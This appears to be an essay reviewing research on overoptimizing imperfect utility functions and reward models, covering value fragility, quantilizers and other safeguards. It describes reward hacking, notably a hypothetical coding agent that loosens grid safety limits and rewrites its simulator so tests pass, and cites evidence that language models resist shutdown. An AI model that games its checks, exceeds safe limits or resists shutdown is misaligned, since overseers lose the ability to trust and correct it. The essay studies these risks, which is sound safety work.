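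Other recent experiments did find harm. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the quality of the selected answers rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied AI models that turn images and instructions into a robot's actions. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose predicted scores were too high. Whether a larger search does harm evidently depends on the function and the task.

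### What stands in for human judgement

Most of these experiments used something other than a person's considered judgement as the true utility. Gao and colleagues used a reward model, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Gui and colleagues used the correctness of programs and other answers. This choice affects what we can infer about people from the results.

Gao's experiment is good evidence that optimizing a function learned from a judge's comparisons can raise the judge's scores for a while and then lower them. The same gold model supplied the training labels and the final scores, so a change in the judge's standards can't explain the decline. The experiment is weaker evidence about how soon a person would become dissatisfied. The gold model had itself learned from human comparisons of ordinary answers, so it may also be unreliable about strange ones. Its scores will understate the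 harm if it shares a small model's mistakes, and overstate it if it scores unusual answers too low. Gao and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real settings because reward models are so similar to one another.

Zhang's longer training runs included tests in medicine and finance with grading criteria from human experts. Scores on these tests fell along with GPT-4.1's assessments, so the decline wasn't merely a quirk of one AI judge. This is only a partial check, because the experts wrote their criteria in advance and didn't judge the answers that the optimizer actually found.

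Correctness is the firmest of these standards, and it shows that some of the harm is real. A program that fails is a bad answer to a programming problem, whatever score a reward model gives it. But correctness applies only to tasks where people already agree on what counts as success. It can't show how people would judge an unfamiliar plan that is good in some ways and bad in others.

None of these stand-ins captures the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want. Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves it out, and mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those people's approval perfectly would still have given a high score to a hand that held nothing. To measure this gap, researchers would have to show people the top-scoring options from larger and larger searches, and give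 them enough time and information to notice such tricks. Gao and colleagues used a stand-in because collecting enough ordinary human labels was already too expensive.

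## How much information would a safe utility function need?

The reward models in Gao's experiment learned from 90,000 comparisons. Each comparison had two possible answers, so it gave them at most one bit about what the gold model preferred, for a total of at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a lower bound on how many bits a fitted function must contain about the true utility before a very capable optimizer can safely maximize it. They argue that this bound is prohibitively large in practice. The proof doesn't determine the bound's size, which ranges from a few bits to billions of terabytes depending on the assumptions.

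### Two ways of knowing nothing

In the model, a designer has a true utility function that gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer gives an agent a fitted function. The agent then learns the exact probability of each outcome under each plan in its environment, and picks the plan with the highest expected score under the fitted function. Both functions depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about. The designer can't adapt the fitted function to the environment, because the agent learns what is possible only after receiving the function.

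Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe using two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average true utility achievable by a plan chosen without knowing anything about the environment or the designer's wishes. Their example is a humanoid robot that is controlled by an untrained neural network and falls over and lies there. The *primordial value* is the best average true utility that results when an agent knows the environment perfectly but maximizes a function containing no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot with such a function would rearrange the world into whatever happened to score highest, which would very likely be terrible for people.

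They assume that the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. A catastrophe is any average result below a threshold between the two. If the threshold were set at the contemporary value, even a result slightly worse than the starting point would count as a catastrophe.

They also describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its score depends on keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. A less capable agent would struggle to get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. The company could fix each loophole after finding it, but it couldn't list them all in advance.

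### What the theorem requires

The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about. Let p be the highest average attainability of any outcome, where the average is over the environments the agent might face. If the agent's average true utility is at least V, the fitted function must contain at least

KL(V‖b) / p

bits about the true utility. Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the utility behind it. KL(V‖b) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability b:

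V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b)).

The theorem assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that knowing which outcomes are attainable gives no information about their utilities.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case, to which we add numbers. Outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each has a 1% chance of being safe (worth 1) and is otherwise unsafe (worth 0). Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. Every plan leads to one attainable outcome, and 60% of plans lead to safe ones. A random plan is therefore worth 0.6 on average, while maximizing a random function is worth only 0.01. We set the threshold at 0.5. Utilities are never negative here, so b can be 0.01.

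Suppose first that the designer knows which outcomes are attainable. With no information about safety, the top-scoring one is safe 1% of the time. Raising that to 50% takes at least

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) = 2.33 bits.

But the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Suppose the outcomes are dealt at random into a million lists, then one list is drawn and only its outcomes are attainable. The designer has to finish the fitted function before the draw, so for an even chance of a safe result, the top-scoring outcome must be safe on about half of the lists. Information about one list doesn't help with another, so the designer needs 2.33 bits for each list, or 2.33 million bits in total, which is about 290 kilobytes.

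A message about two and a half times as long is enough to reach the threshold. In what Marklund and colleagues call a contingency plan, the designer lists safe outcomes in order, and the agent brings about the first one that turns out to be attainable. Because one outcome in 100 is safe, identifying the next safe one takes about 8 bits on average. A list of about 690,000 safe outcomes (0.7 megabytes) gives an even chance that the agent can attain at least one. A list of 4.6 million (4.7 megabytes) raises the chance to 99%.

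### Is that a lot?

The next table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and gives the minimum for other values of b and p.

| Baseline b | KL factor | p = one in a million | p = one in a billion | p = one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 bits | 0.29 megabytes | 0.29 gigabytes | 290 gigabytes |
| One in a million | 9.0 bits | 1.1 megabytes | 1.1 gigabytes | 1.1 terabytes |
| 10^−100 | 165 bits | 21 megabytes | 21 gigabytes | 21 terabytes |

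Making safe outcomes rarer hardly matters, because the KL factor grows only with the logarithm of 1/b. Attainability matters much more.

How large these numbers are in practice depends on how the designer conveys the information. Supplying 2.3 million bits by answering one comparison every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take one person more than two years. Supplying the 290 gigabytes in the top right corner this way would require every person alive to answer nearly 300 comparisons, although a file of that size fits on a laptop.

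Marklund and colleagues suggest a far larger quantity. An outcome for the coding agent is a full record of the prompts, data and logs it will ever receive, and they suggest that specifying one might take terabytes. A contingency plan might need millions or billions of these records, so the designer would have to supply millions or billions of terabytes.

This estimate replaces the theorem's KL factor with a much larger quantity. By the paper's own account, the KL factor grows with the number of bits needed to identify *some* safe outcome. Writing out a particular outcome in full can take far more bits. If one record in 100 is safe and the designer and agent share a numbered list of possible records, about 8 bits identify the next safe one, even if each record is a terabyte long. With a threshold of 0.5, the KL factor reaches half a terabyte only if about one of the 2^(8 trillion) possible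 one-terabyte records is safe.

Sensible and safe records are a minute share of all terabyte-long strings, because most such strings are meaningless noise. This doesn't justify the larger estimate, since an agent can't produce most of that noise and the designer needn't rule out records that can't occur. If noise is both worthless and unattainable, a record's attainability is evidence about its value, and the theorem no longer applies.

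### When one outcome tells us about another

The most important assumption is that outcomes have independent utilities. Under this assumption, an agent that learns that a pot of soup with 50 teaspoons of salt is disgusting learns nothing about a pot with 51.

Suppose instead that safety follows a rule. Each outcome has 10,000 yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and an outcome is safe if seven particular features have the right answers. About one outcome in 128 is then safe, slightly fewer than in the toy case. Naming a feature and its right answer takes about 14.3 bits, so the whole rule takes about 100. An agent that has the rule needs no contingency plan, because it can check any outcome it finds. Those 100 bits would still be enough if each outcome had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being attainable. If utilities were independent, the theorem would require more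 than two trillion bits in that case.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows some generalization. They group outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same utility and different cells have independent utilities. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the highest average attainability of any cell, which is the probability that a capable agent can reach an outcome in that cell.

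They argue that this won't help much. In an environment without chance, they assume that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, since similar outcomes should be about equally easy to reach. A cell is then exactly as hard to attain as a single outcome, so the bound doesn't change.

The energy grid is a counterexample to that step. Nobody can guarantee one exact log of next year's operations, because the weather will affect every entry. "A year without a blackout" covers a huge number of logs, at least one for each way the weather might go. Only a few of them will be attainable, but a competent operator can nearly always attain one. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable independently with a probability of one in a million. The agent can then attain at least one 63% of the time. With the KL factor of 2.33 bits, the minimum falls from 2.33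 million bits to less than four.

So the theorem gives a prohibitively large number only if people's values are a very long list of unrelated facts. Marklund and colleagues leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

### A little optimization with a poor function

The theorem also assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes without restraint. Marklund and colleagues show what can happen when these assumptions don't hold, in a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*.

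Suppose a million plans look equally good beforehand. Half are good, with a true utility of 1 and a score of 1. One is terrible, with a true utility of −1 and a score of 10. The rest are useless, with a true utility and score of 0. The restrained agent picks each plan with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score), where λ is the optimization pressure, rather than simply taking the top-scoring plan.

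| Pressure λ | Chance of the terrible plan | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.01% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.71 |
| 1.5 | 54% | −0.17 |
| 2 | 99% | −0.98 |

According to the theorem, for any amount of information above zero, there is a fitted function that contains no more than that amount and beats the contemporary value on average at some pressure. The theorem assumes only that the sets of plans and outcomes are finite and that plans that looked equally good beforehand sometimes differ in fact.

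The proof shrinks the true utility to a tiny fraction of its size and adds random noise. The scores are then almost all noise, but the noise is as likely to raise the score of a bad plan as of a good one, so a slight preference for high scores is on average a slight preference for better plans. The initial rate of improvement is that fraction times the variance of true utility among the starting plans. With very few bits, the improvement may be too small to notice. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a designer's existing function will work this way, and it gives no way to find how strongly to optimize. In the table, the best result and a very bad one are only half a unit of λ apart.

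### Complex and fragile

Long before this theorem, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values are hard to specify because "Value isn't just complicated, it's fragile." He imagines a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, which finds one superb experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. A third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so it can't enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks losing any one of these dimensions of value would make the future worthless.

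A utility function is *complex* if even its shortest full description is long. It is *fragile* if a small mistake in a description of it loses nearly all the value once someone maximizes the result.

The length of a utility function's description doesn't determine how much value is lost when part of it is missing. Suppose a reader wants a library to hold a million particular books and values each equally. The list is long, but if the librarian loses one entry and buys every other book, the reader loses only a millionth of the value. "The smaller of happiness and beauty" takes six words to write, but an optimizer that has lost the word "beauty" can pursue happiness alone and let beauty fall to zero, which reduces the function's value to zero.

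Marklund and colleagues' toy case is like the library. The contingency plan is long, but an error in its first entry matters only when that outcome is attainable, which happens one time in a million. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the agent ends up with an unsafe outcome about 1% more often. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a safe utility function must be complex, but gives little support to the claim that small errors in it are disastrous.

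Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on values taking many bits to specify. Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if someone had an exact 1,000-byte (8,000-bit) definition of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall rapidly.

The danger depends on values being both complex and fragile. An approximate function will do if they are complex but robust, and someone may manage to write them down exactly if they are fragile but simple.

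Most of the evidence for fragility comes from examples that remove a whole component of the utility function. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with observing that these examples, which are Yudkowsky's, are quite specific sorts of small difference. Getting a weight moderately wrong is also a small difference, and it did very little harm in the household budget. The more general argument is that true and fitted utility stop being correlated far from familiar options, so an option that maximizes one scores no better on the other than a random option. Carlsmith calls this argument far from airtight without an account of when and why the correlation breaks down, which depends on things like the tails of the error distribution.

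### Are other people's values close enough?

If small differences in values are ruinous under extreme optimization, the differences between people should be ruinous too. Carlsmith has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a happy life inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would destroy nearly all value if they controlled the future. Classical and negative utilitarians think in similar ways and often belong to the same communities. But an all-powerful classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian, who wants only to minimize suffering, might prefer it empty. Even two hedonists could define pleasure slightly differently. The argument even implies that you shouldn't trust your future self, whose values may have changed a little after reading a book.

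One answer is that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. But Carlsmith does not accept the bleak conclusion either, and expects that a great many people would do far better with such power than a machine that maximized only paperclips. If so, the general argument for fragility is wrong about people, and working out why might show when it is wrong about AI systems.

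Family affection raises the same doubt. Someone can love a brother without knowing exactly what he wants. If that person slowly became far more intelligent and powerful, the fragility argument would seem to imply that they would bring about a future the brother would bitterly regret. Most people would expect to do much better. They wouldn't rate a trillion possible futures for him and impose the highest-rated one, partly because they can foresee that this would go wrong.

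This is reasonable evidence that imperfect care needn't end in disaster, though nobody has seen such care operate at that scale, and people may be poor judges of what they would do with unlimited power. The person is also a counterexample only if they don't maximize a fixed estimate of the brother's utility.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes two kinds of imperfect care. An AI might have all of human values but give them a low weight, or it might have only some of them. In the household budget, a good with a weight of 1% still gets 1% of the money, so an AI that gave 1% of its weight to everything people value might leave them a small but good share of the universe. An AI with 99% of the components could still lack one that people can't do without. The supplement argues that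 partial success in training would produce the second kind of care, and that people would then get nothing. As before, the weak point is that whether people get nothing depends on which components are missing.

### Do trained models already have the information?

Until recently, anyone who wanted to give a computer a utility function had to write it in code or fit it to examples. Language models have changed this, because they learn from an enormous amount of text in which people say what they like, regret and condemn.

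In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that GPT-4 should make people more optimistic about specifying values, because it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a model whether any given outcome was good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. They could then use the model itself as the utility function. Barnett doesn't claim that such a model cares about maximizing human value, only that it can state openly which outcomes are valuable.

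In terms of Marklund and colleagues' theorem, the function needs just as many bits when the model is trained on text, but they come from text people have already written. The designer then has to supply only what the model hasn't learned, which may be very short. One reader of Barnett's essay summed up the idea as a piece of code that queries GPT about what's good. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models partly on principles written in plain English, which works because the models have already learned what the words mean.

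The amount of information anyone would need to convey is also limited. Barnett quotes an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky says that a brain is not infinitely complicated, so some finite message describes every judgement its owner would make. Yudkowsky's point was that a finite message could still be very long. But even if describing a brain took a thousand terabytes, that would be a thousandth of the million terabytes at the lower end of Marklund and colleagues' range. If true utility consists of a person's considered judgements, those judgements can't be independent across so many outcomes, because no brain could contain them all. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most two terabytes, which is more than most of the minimums in the earlier table.

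Another reader objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a very short program, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while an AI system could consult its own knowledge of human values at every step. That would make the AI system more convenient to consult, but it doesn't show that its judgement, or the stranger's, would be good enough to maximize.

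Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty was always getting values into an AI's preferences, and that getting them into its predictions is much easier. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why values might get into an AI's predictions but not its preferences. An AI with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so almost any training will correct those beliefs, but an AI with the wrong preferences can still predict the world well. A critic answered that developers can penalize bad choices in training just as they penalize bad predictions. However, developers can penalize bad choices only on the examples they include, and many different preferences will fit those examples equally well.

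An AI that sincerely adopted a model's judgements as its utility function would still face the optimizer's problem, because even a model that predicts people's judgements very accurately may overrate a few strange outcomes. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, accepts that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but asks whether this will survive a large increase in optimization pressure. An online discussion called *fragility of value vs llms* recommends a language model as a first guess for a system that goes on learning, but warns that it would be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs found or designed to fool it.

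Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand that a model's moral judgement be better than a human's. That seems right for a model that advises someone choosing among a few ordinary plans. But human-level judgement is too low a standard for unlimited maximization, because an optimizer can exploit people's mistakes too, as with the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp its ball.

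## Can an optimizer be used safely with a function known to be imperfect?

Someone who knows that a fitted function contains errors can correct its scores, consult other functions that fit the same person's judgements, search less hard, or keep questioning that person as the search reaches new options. Any of these can prevent a disaster, but each depends on knowledge that the fitted function doesn't contain.

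### Correcting the scores

The optimizer's curse makes the highest score too optimistic on average. In *The optimizer’s curse*, Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a prior before choosing. If true utilities and errors both follow bell curves, the corrected score is

m + s × (score − m).

Here m is the average utility we expected before seeing the score, and s is the variance of true utility divided by the sum of the variances of true utility and error. The less reliable a score is, the more it shrinks towards m, so statisticians call the method *shrinkage*.

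Shrinking each score toward a prior mean works very well on Yudkowsky's ten options, where the scores have a standard error of 2 for the five good options and 100 for the five bad ones. This assumes that someone knows how reliable each score is and gives every option the same prior, with a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of 15. The fraction of a score's distance from the prior mean that is kept, s, is 0.98 for the good options, so a score of 12.3 becomes 12.0. For the bad ones s is 0.022, so a score of 100 becomes −2.7. A bad option would need a score of about 770 to win, which would take an error of nearly eight standard deviations.

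An optimizer's choice doesn't bias the corrected estimates described in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, provided the prior and the error sizes are right. One reader objects that these are just new estimates, which could suffer from the same problem as the original scores. But the original scores are correct on average for an option of a given true utility, whereas the corrected estimates are correct on average for a given set of scores, which is what the optimizer uses to choose.

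When every score is equally reliable, the correction leaves the ranking unchanged. In the earlier search of a million options, the correction halves the forecast to the correct value, but the optimizer picks the same option with the same regret. Another reader says the main benefit in such cases is being able to budget for a lower result.

A third reader asks where the prior should come from. It can sometimes be estimated from the scores themselves, as in an example from the same discussion. There are ten boxes of gold coins. The first is labelled 50, and that label is exact. The other labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and each is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. All nine of those boxes hold 45 coins, so the first box is the best choice, even though another is labelled 60.

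We can work out most of this from the labels. The nine average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone would produce a variance of 66.5. That leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so s is 5/71.5, or 0.07. The corrected estimate for the box marked 60 is 49.4, which makes the box marked 50 the better choice.

This calculation relied on knowing the size of the dice, and shrinkage can fail badly when the error estimates are wrong. Under the power law described earlier, an option scoring 5 is worth 1.1 on average and one scoring 100 is worth 0.04, so a correct adjustment ranks the 5 higher. Someone who assumes bell-curve errors might halve both scores and choose the 100. Shrinkage wouldn't have helped Dantzig either, unless he already suspected the salt. His figures for bouillon were accurate, and treating dry weight as an equally unreliable guide to every menu would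 have left the cubes on top. Yudkowsky objects more generally that a wide enough search will find the flaws in a prior or in the error estimates, just as it does in a utility function.

### Keeping every function that fits

If several utility functions fit the tested judgements, the designer can keep them all. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) recommends the option with the smallest *maximum regret*. An option's regret under one function is how far its utility falls short of the best available option's, and its maximum regret is the largest such shortfall across all the remaining functions.

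Suppose the tester has seen only options in which happiness and beauty rise together, so that "only happiness counts" and "only beauty counts" both fit. Under the earlier cost limit, three of the available options are:

| Option | Happiness | Beauty | Regret if only happiness counts | Regret if only beauty counts | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All happiness | 4.25 | 0 | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
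| All beauty | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Even split | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The rule picks the even split and guarantees a regret of at most 0.93. The same guarantee holds for every weighted average of the two functions. The even split is the best available choice for the average that weights them equally.

The rule does much worse with the soup. The tester's 55 answers fit both a function in which more salt is always better and one in which utility falls after the tenth teaspoon.

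| Teaspoons | Utility if more is always better | Utility if it falls after 10 | Regret in the first case | Regret in the second case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 40 | 40 | −50 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 100 | −170 | 0 | 180 | 180 |

Minimizing the maximum regret means serving soup with 40 teaspoons of salt. Whichever function is right, the result is at most 60 worse than the best option, but this doesn't limit how bad the result itself can be. The sensible soup has a huge maximum regret because of the far-fetched chance that 100 teaspoons are delicious. A rule that compared only worst cases would serve 10 teaspoons, but it would let any far-fetched pessimistic function determine the choice.

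Minimax regret also compares differences in utility between functions, so someone has to put them on the same scale. That is easy for the soup, because the two functions agree up to 10 teaspoons. A harder problem is that the guarantee covers only the functions in the set and weighted averages of them. If Dantzig had kept a dozen functions that all ignored salt, the optimizer might have chosen bouillon under every one of them.

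### Averaging over the functions

Another approach is to give each function a probability and maximize the weighted average of their utilities. If the two soup functions are equally likely, 10 teaspoons have an average utility of 10, 40 have −5 and 100 have −35, so the optimizer serves 10. But if the tester thinks the simpler function has a 70% chance of being right, the average for 100 teaspoons rises to 19. The optimizer then serves 100, even though the tester thinks there is a 30% chance that the soup is worth −170.

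Knowing that the function may be wrong is not enough to change what an optimizer does. In *All I know is Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong considers an agent that knows the fitted function and thinks each possible error is exactly as likely as its opposite. The errors cancel in the average, so the agent maximizes the fitted function as if it were certain to be right. In the soup example, 100 teaspoons of salt are worth −170 to one person and 370 to the salt lover. The average is 100, the same value the fitted function gives.

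Armstrong breaks the symmetry by adding the fact that maximizing the fitted function turns out worse than some default. That rules out the salt lover, and the optimizer stops at 10 teaspoons. In the comments, a reader replies that with many possible errors this fact rules out very little. An agent that knows its highest-scoring plan is bad will switch to a quite different plan that also scores high, and it has learned nothing about that plan. Dantzig's program did much the same when it switched from bouillon to bran. Armstrong concedes that a single bit of information can't help much.

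Knowing that returns diminish is more useful. Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* describes a robot that can stand on a left or a right square, only one of which is worth anything. Suppose, to simplify, that the robot has 100 turns, moving takes no time, and the left square has a 60% chance of being the valuable one. If every turn on the valuable square counts equally, the robot should spend all 100 turns on the left, for an average of 60, compared with 50 for an even split. Even someone who cares only about the right square could accept this policy in advance, as long as they didn't know which square would be more likely to be valuable.

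Now let the value of n turns on the correct square be √n. Staying on the left averages 0.6 × √100 = 6. Spending 69 turns on the left and 31 on the right averages 7.2, the highest possible average. Splitting the turns does better because the first few turns on the right add much more value than the last few on the left. Armstrong suggests that people fear extreme outcomes because they know their own values have similar diminishing returns. For example, a universe with twice the friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both.

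Armstrong concludes that we needn't unduly fear an optimizer that averages over functions if the functions share a common scale, the averaging accounts for diminishing returns, and the right function is among the candidates and has a fair probability. The last condition seems the hardest to ensure, because a preference for simple functions will make the right one look unlikely if it is complicated. A reader adds that it is hard to infer how quickly returns diminish, and that functions whose returns diminish slowly could dominate the average. Armstrong proposes rescaling them, though *When Goodharting is optimal* says that every standard way of rescaling introduces some distortion.

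### Searching less hard

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed keeping the function and limiting the search. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a *quantilizer* starts from a base distribution, such as the plans people make, weighted by how often they make them. It ranks the plans by the function's score and draws one at random from the top fraction q.

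A quantilizer with q = 1% draws from the top 1% of plans, which makes each plan at most 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Expected harm is the sum of each plan's probability times its harm, so it also rises by a factor of at most 100, or 1/q in general. Suppose one in 100,000 of the suppers people plan would put someone in hospital. The quantilizer would pick such a supper at most one time in 1,000, however wrongly the function scores it, while a maximizer might pick one every time.

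The next table applies this to an earlier example. One option in 10,000 is worth about −10 but scores 100 too high, and the other options follow a bell curve around 0.

| Fraction q | Limit on the increase in expected harm | Chance of an overrated option | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.1% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10% | 2.1 |
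| 0.01% | 10,000 | 100% | −10 |

Marklund and colleagues prove that limiting optimization by the right amount can give good results, but someone still has to choose q without seeing the last column.

The quantilizer achieves the highest average score of any method that makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as before. A KL penalty doesn't limit how much more likely a single option can become. In the earlier power-law example with t = 10,000, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats made some options a billion times as likely as before.

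A quantilizer's safety depends on its base distribution. If the distribution consists of menus people eat, 200 bouillon cubes almost never appear in it, so the quantilizer almost never picks them. But nearly every random combination of Dantzig's 500 foods is inedible, so if the distribution consists of those, most of the top 1% is inedible too. Harmful plans have to be much rarer than q. If one plan in 100 is harmful, those plans could fill the top 1%, and a quantilizer drawing from it would choose a harmful one every time.

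Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes another assumption, that the base distribution comes from a teacher who adequately demonstrates anything left out of the score. Carey proves that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if there is a limit on how much the score can underrate a plan. Without that limit, unscored benefits can offset unscored harms in the demonstrations. Suppose one plan in 100 does an unscored harm of 100 and another brings an unscored benefit of 100. They cancel out on average, so the demonstrations look fine, but if the harmful plans have the highest scores, the quantilizer picks one every time. If both harms and benefits could be arbitrarily large, only copying the demonstrations exactly would guarantee anything.

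Carey also tested quantilizers on three computer games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated one-legged robot earned points for leaning forward instead of hopping, and a maximizer leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three games. The strictest one, with q = 1%, also hopped substantially better than a simple imitator, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game in which the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee concerns an exact distribution, which Carey's systems could only approximate from a limited number of demonstrations.

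A quantilizer gives less protection when it is used repeatedly. Over 1,000 suppers, a household that follows the base distribution has a 1% chance of ending up in hospital, while one that uses the 1% quantilizer could have a 63% chance. If the quantilizer chooses each step of a ten-step plan separately, a particular sequence can become 100^10 times as likely as under the base distribution. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games for similar reasons. How to train one is also an open problem, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter.

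The main drawback is that a 1% quantilizer mostly produces plans of a quality that people reach about once in 100 attempts. If the goal is a cure that no human researcher would propose, the base distribution will hardly include it.

### Asking again, changing the function and stopping

Before acting on an option the optimizer proposes, the designer can show it to the person, add their answer to the tested set and refit the function. In the soup example, the tester could have asked about 11 teaspoons before the optimizer served any. Dantzig followed this procedure informally each time he capped the amount of a food.

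Asking about the options the optimizer picks is much more efficient than random testing, because those are the options where an error matters. Boutilier and colleagues choose questions by how much the answers could reduce maximum regret. In the soup example, asking whether 12 teaspoons are better than 10 eliminates one of the two functions and reduces the maximum regret from 60 to zero. They compared a strategy that asks about the most uncertain part of the utility function with one that concentrates on the parts relevant to the current recommendation. The first has the better theoretical guarantee, but the second worked much better in practice. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues likewise found optimal or nearly optimal products with far fewer questions in *Regret-Based Utility Elicitation*, using strategies like the second.

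These savings are possible because nobody has to ask about options that are out of reach or clearly inferior. But new options may come into reach as the optimizer becomes more capable, so the questioning has to continue. The person must also see each option before it takes effect and be able to judge it, which the people watching the robotic hand could not do.

A more systematic version changes which features the function includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the true utility it adds per unit of cost. With 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty, happiness is four times as sensitive, so the optimizer should trade beauty for happiness. They prove that the process converges to the best feasible option if the function always includes the most and least sensitive features, the others stay fixed, and Compactness holds. Neth objects that this requires measuring every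 feature and knowing how much each contributes to true utility, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. It also requires holding constant features that may be impossible to measure.

Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", requires the designer to know only whether things are getting better or worse. The designer builds the best proxy they can, maximizes it until true utility starts to fall, then stops and looks for a better one. For the optimizer that starts with 2 units of happiness and 4 of beauty, stopping at the peak avoids the later fall to 4.25. If true utility falls from the first step, the designer stops the optimizer close to where it started. The method limits the damage but doesn't guarantee the best option, or even an improvement.

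Neth raises three difficulties with stopping the optimizer once things get worse. First, people may be unable to tell whether a complicated value is rising or falling. Second, they may notice a decline too late. If the optimizer has already reached 4.17 units of happiness by then, true utility has dropped to 5.17. Third, the optimizer may not be the cause of the changes people see. A natural disaster can make things worse while the optimizer is helping, and good luck can hide the harm it is doing. This approach also depends on gradual change, because noticing a decline doesn't help if the first bad step is irreversible.

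If the optimizer is an AI system, someone must also be able to switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. Neth thinks making AI systems possible to switch off is probably easier than building an optimal proxy for every situation.

### Uncertainty that disappears

Designers could build caution into the agent instead of relying on people to intervene. The agent would treat its utility function as an estimate of what people want, avoid options whose value is uncertain, and learn from people's reactions. Yudkowsky argues that this protects people only while the agent is highly uncertain about the options for which its function is wrong.

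The agent needs some definition of what it is trying to learn. As it gathers evidence, its estimate approaches whatever fits that definition, which may not be what people want. In Yudkowsky's example, the designers define human values in terms of human brains. This definition is wrong from the start, but the error doesn't matter while the AI is young and knows little about brains. When people protest that killing the cat is bad, it treats the protest as evidence and stops. A more advanced AI scans a brain and concludes that, under the definition, people most want heroin. It already has all the information that counts under the definition, so it learns nothing new when people shout "stop", and it carries on.

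Making the uncertainty permanent doesn't solve this. If no evidence can reduce it, human protests can't influence the agent either. An agent cautious enough to avoid every possible error might never act, and its frustrated programmers might then switch off the caution in cases that seem safe.

This argument shows that learning can remove a safeguard, but not that it usually will. A definition based on what people would say after careful reflection might be much closer to the truth than one based on cravings. The agent could also remain uncertain about whether the definition is right, but someone would have to specify what counts as evidence against it. The protection lasts only while the agent treats human objections as evidence.

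### Must a capable agent maximize an evaluation?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that a capable agent doesn't have to search for whatever scores highest on some evaluation. He imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could raise a child who cares about working hard, or one who cares about finding plans that she would rate as hard work. The second child benefits from any plan that fools her, and a cleverer child will find more of them. The first child gains nothing by fooling her, because that child wants to work hard, not just appear to.

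The first child will still misjudge some plans. But the child considers only a few plans, which come to mind because they involve studying, and doesn't search every possible plan for the one it rates highest. A child who knows that such a search would turn up plans it misjudges has a reason not to run it. If Turner is right, an agent's values don't need to be accurate on every conceivable option, because the agent isn't looking for the options on which they fail.

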